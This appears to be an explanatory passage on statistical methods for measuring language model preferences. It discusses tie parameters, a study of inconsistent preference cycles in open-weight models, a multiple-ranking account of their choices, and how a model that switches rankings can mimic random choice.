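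The formula can also be used to test whether a general preference for the middle explains the ties. If it does, ν should be the same for every pair. We can calculate ν by dividing the probability of a tie by the square root of the product of the other two probabilities. If ν is much higher for pairs about abortion and immigration than for pairs about punctuality and tidiness, a general preference for the middle can't be the whole explanation.

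### Inconsistent cycles

Thurstonian models assume that each respondent chooses according to a single ranking, with some random noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this assumption on seven open-weight language models, which compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

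Mazeika and colleagues found that such cycles were very rare in large models. Chawla and colleagues' test is stricter because it also detects inconsistent probabilities. Suppose a model prefers privacy to security 90% of the time and security to equality 90% of the time. If its choices came from a single ranking with independent noise, it would prefer privacy to equality at least 90% of the time. A rate of 60% would violate this condition without creating a cycle. The models violated it significantly on every task, even when the researchers held the prompt and the order of the options fixed.

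Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several internally consistent rankings and uses different ones on different occasions. They also assume that the model chooses between the two statements at random with probability α, and otherwise follows a ranking. If the rankings imply a 90% preference and α is 0.5, the observed preference will be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 70%.

This account often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. Describing Gemma 4 31B's choices in the runaway-car dilemmas took one ranking, while describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's took almost five. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the rankings reflect the incompatible values of the many people whose writing and feedback shaped the models. But some models' choices about city populations also took several rankings to describe, and people's values hardly differ there, so some of the rankings may be different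 ways of guessing.

A model that switches between rankings can also get a neutral score. If it ranks privacy first, security second and equality third half the time, and reverses the order the other half, it will choose each value in each pair 50% of the time. A model that chooses at random will produce the same figures. If each pair is presented in a fresh conversation, no analysis of the choices can distinguish the two models. Presenting all three pairs in the same conversation could distinguish them, because the first model's answers would form a consistent ranking each time, while the second model's would form a cycle in one conversation out of four.
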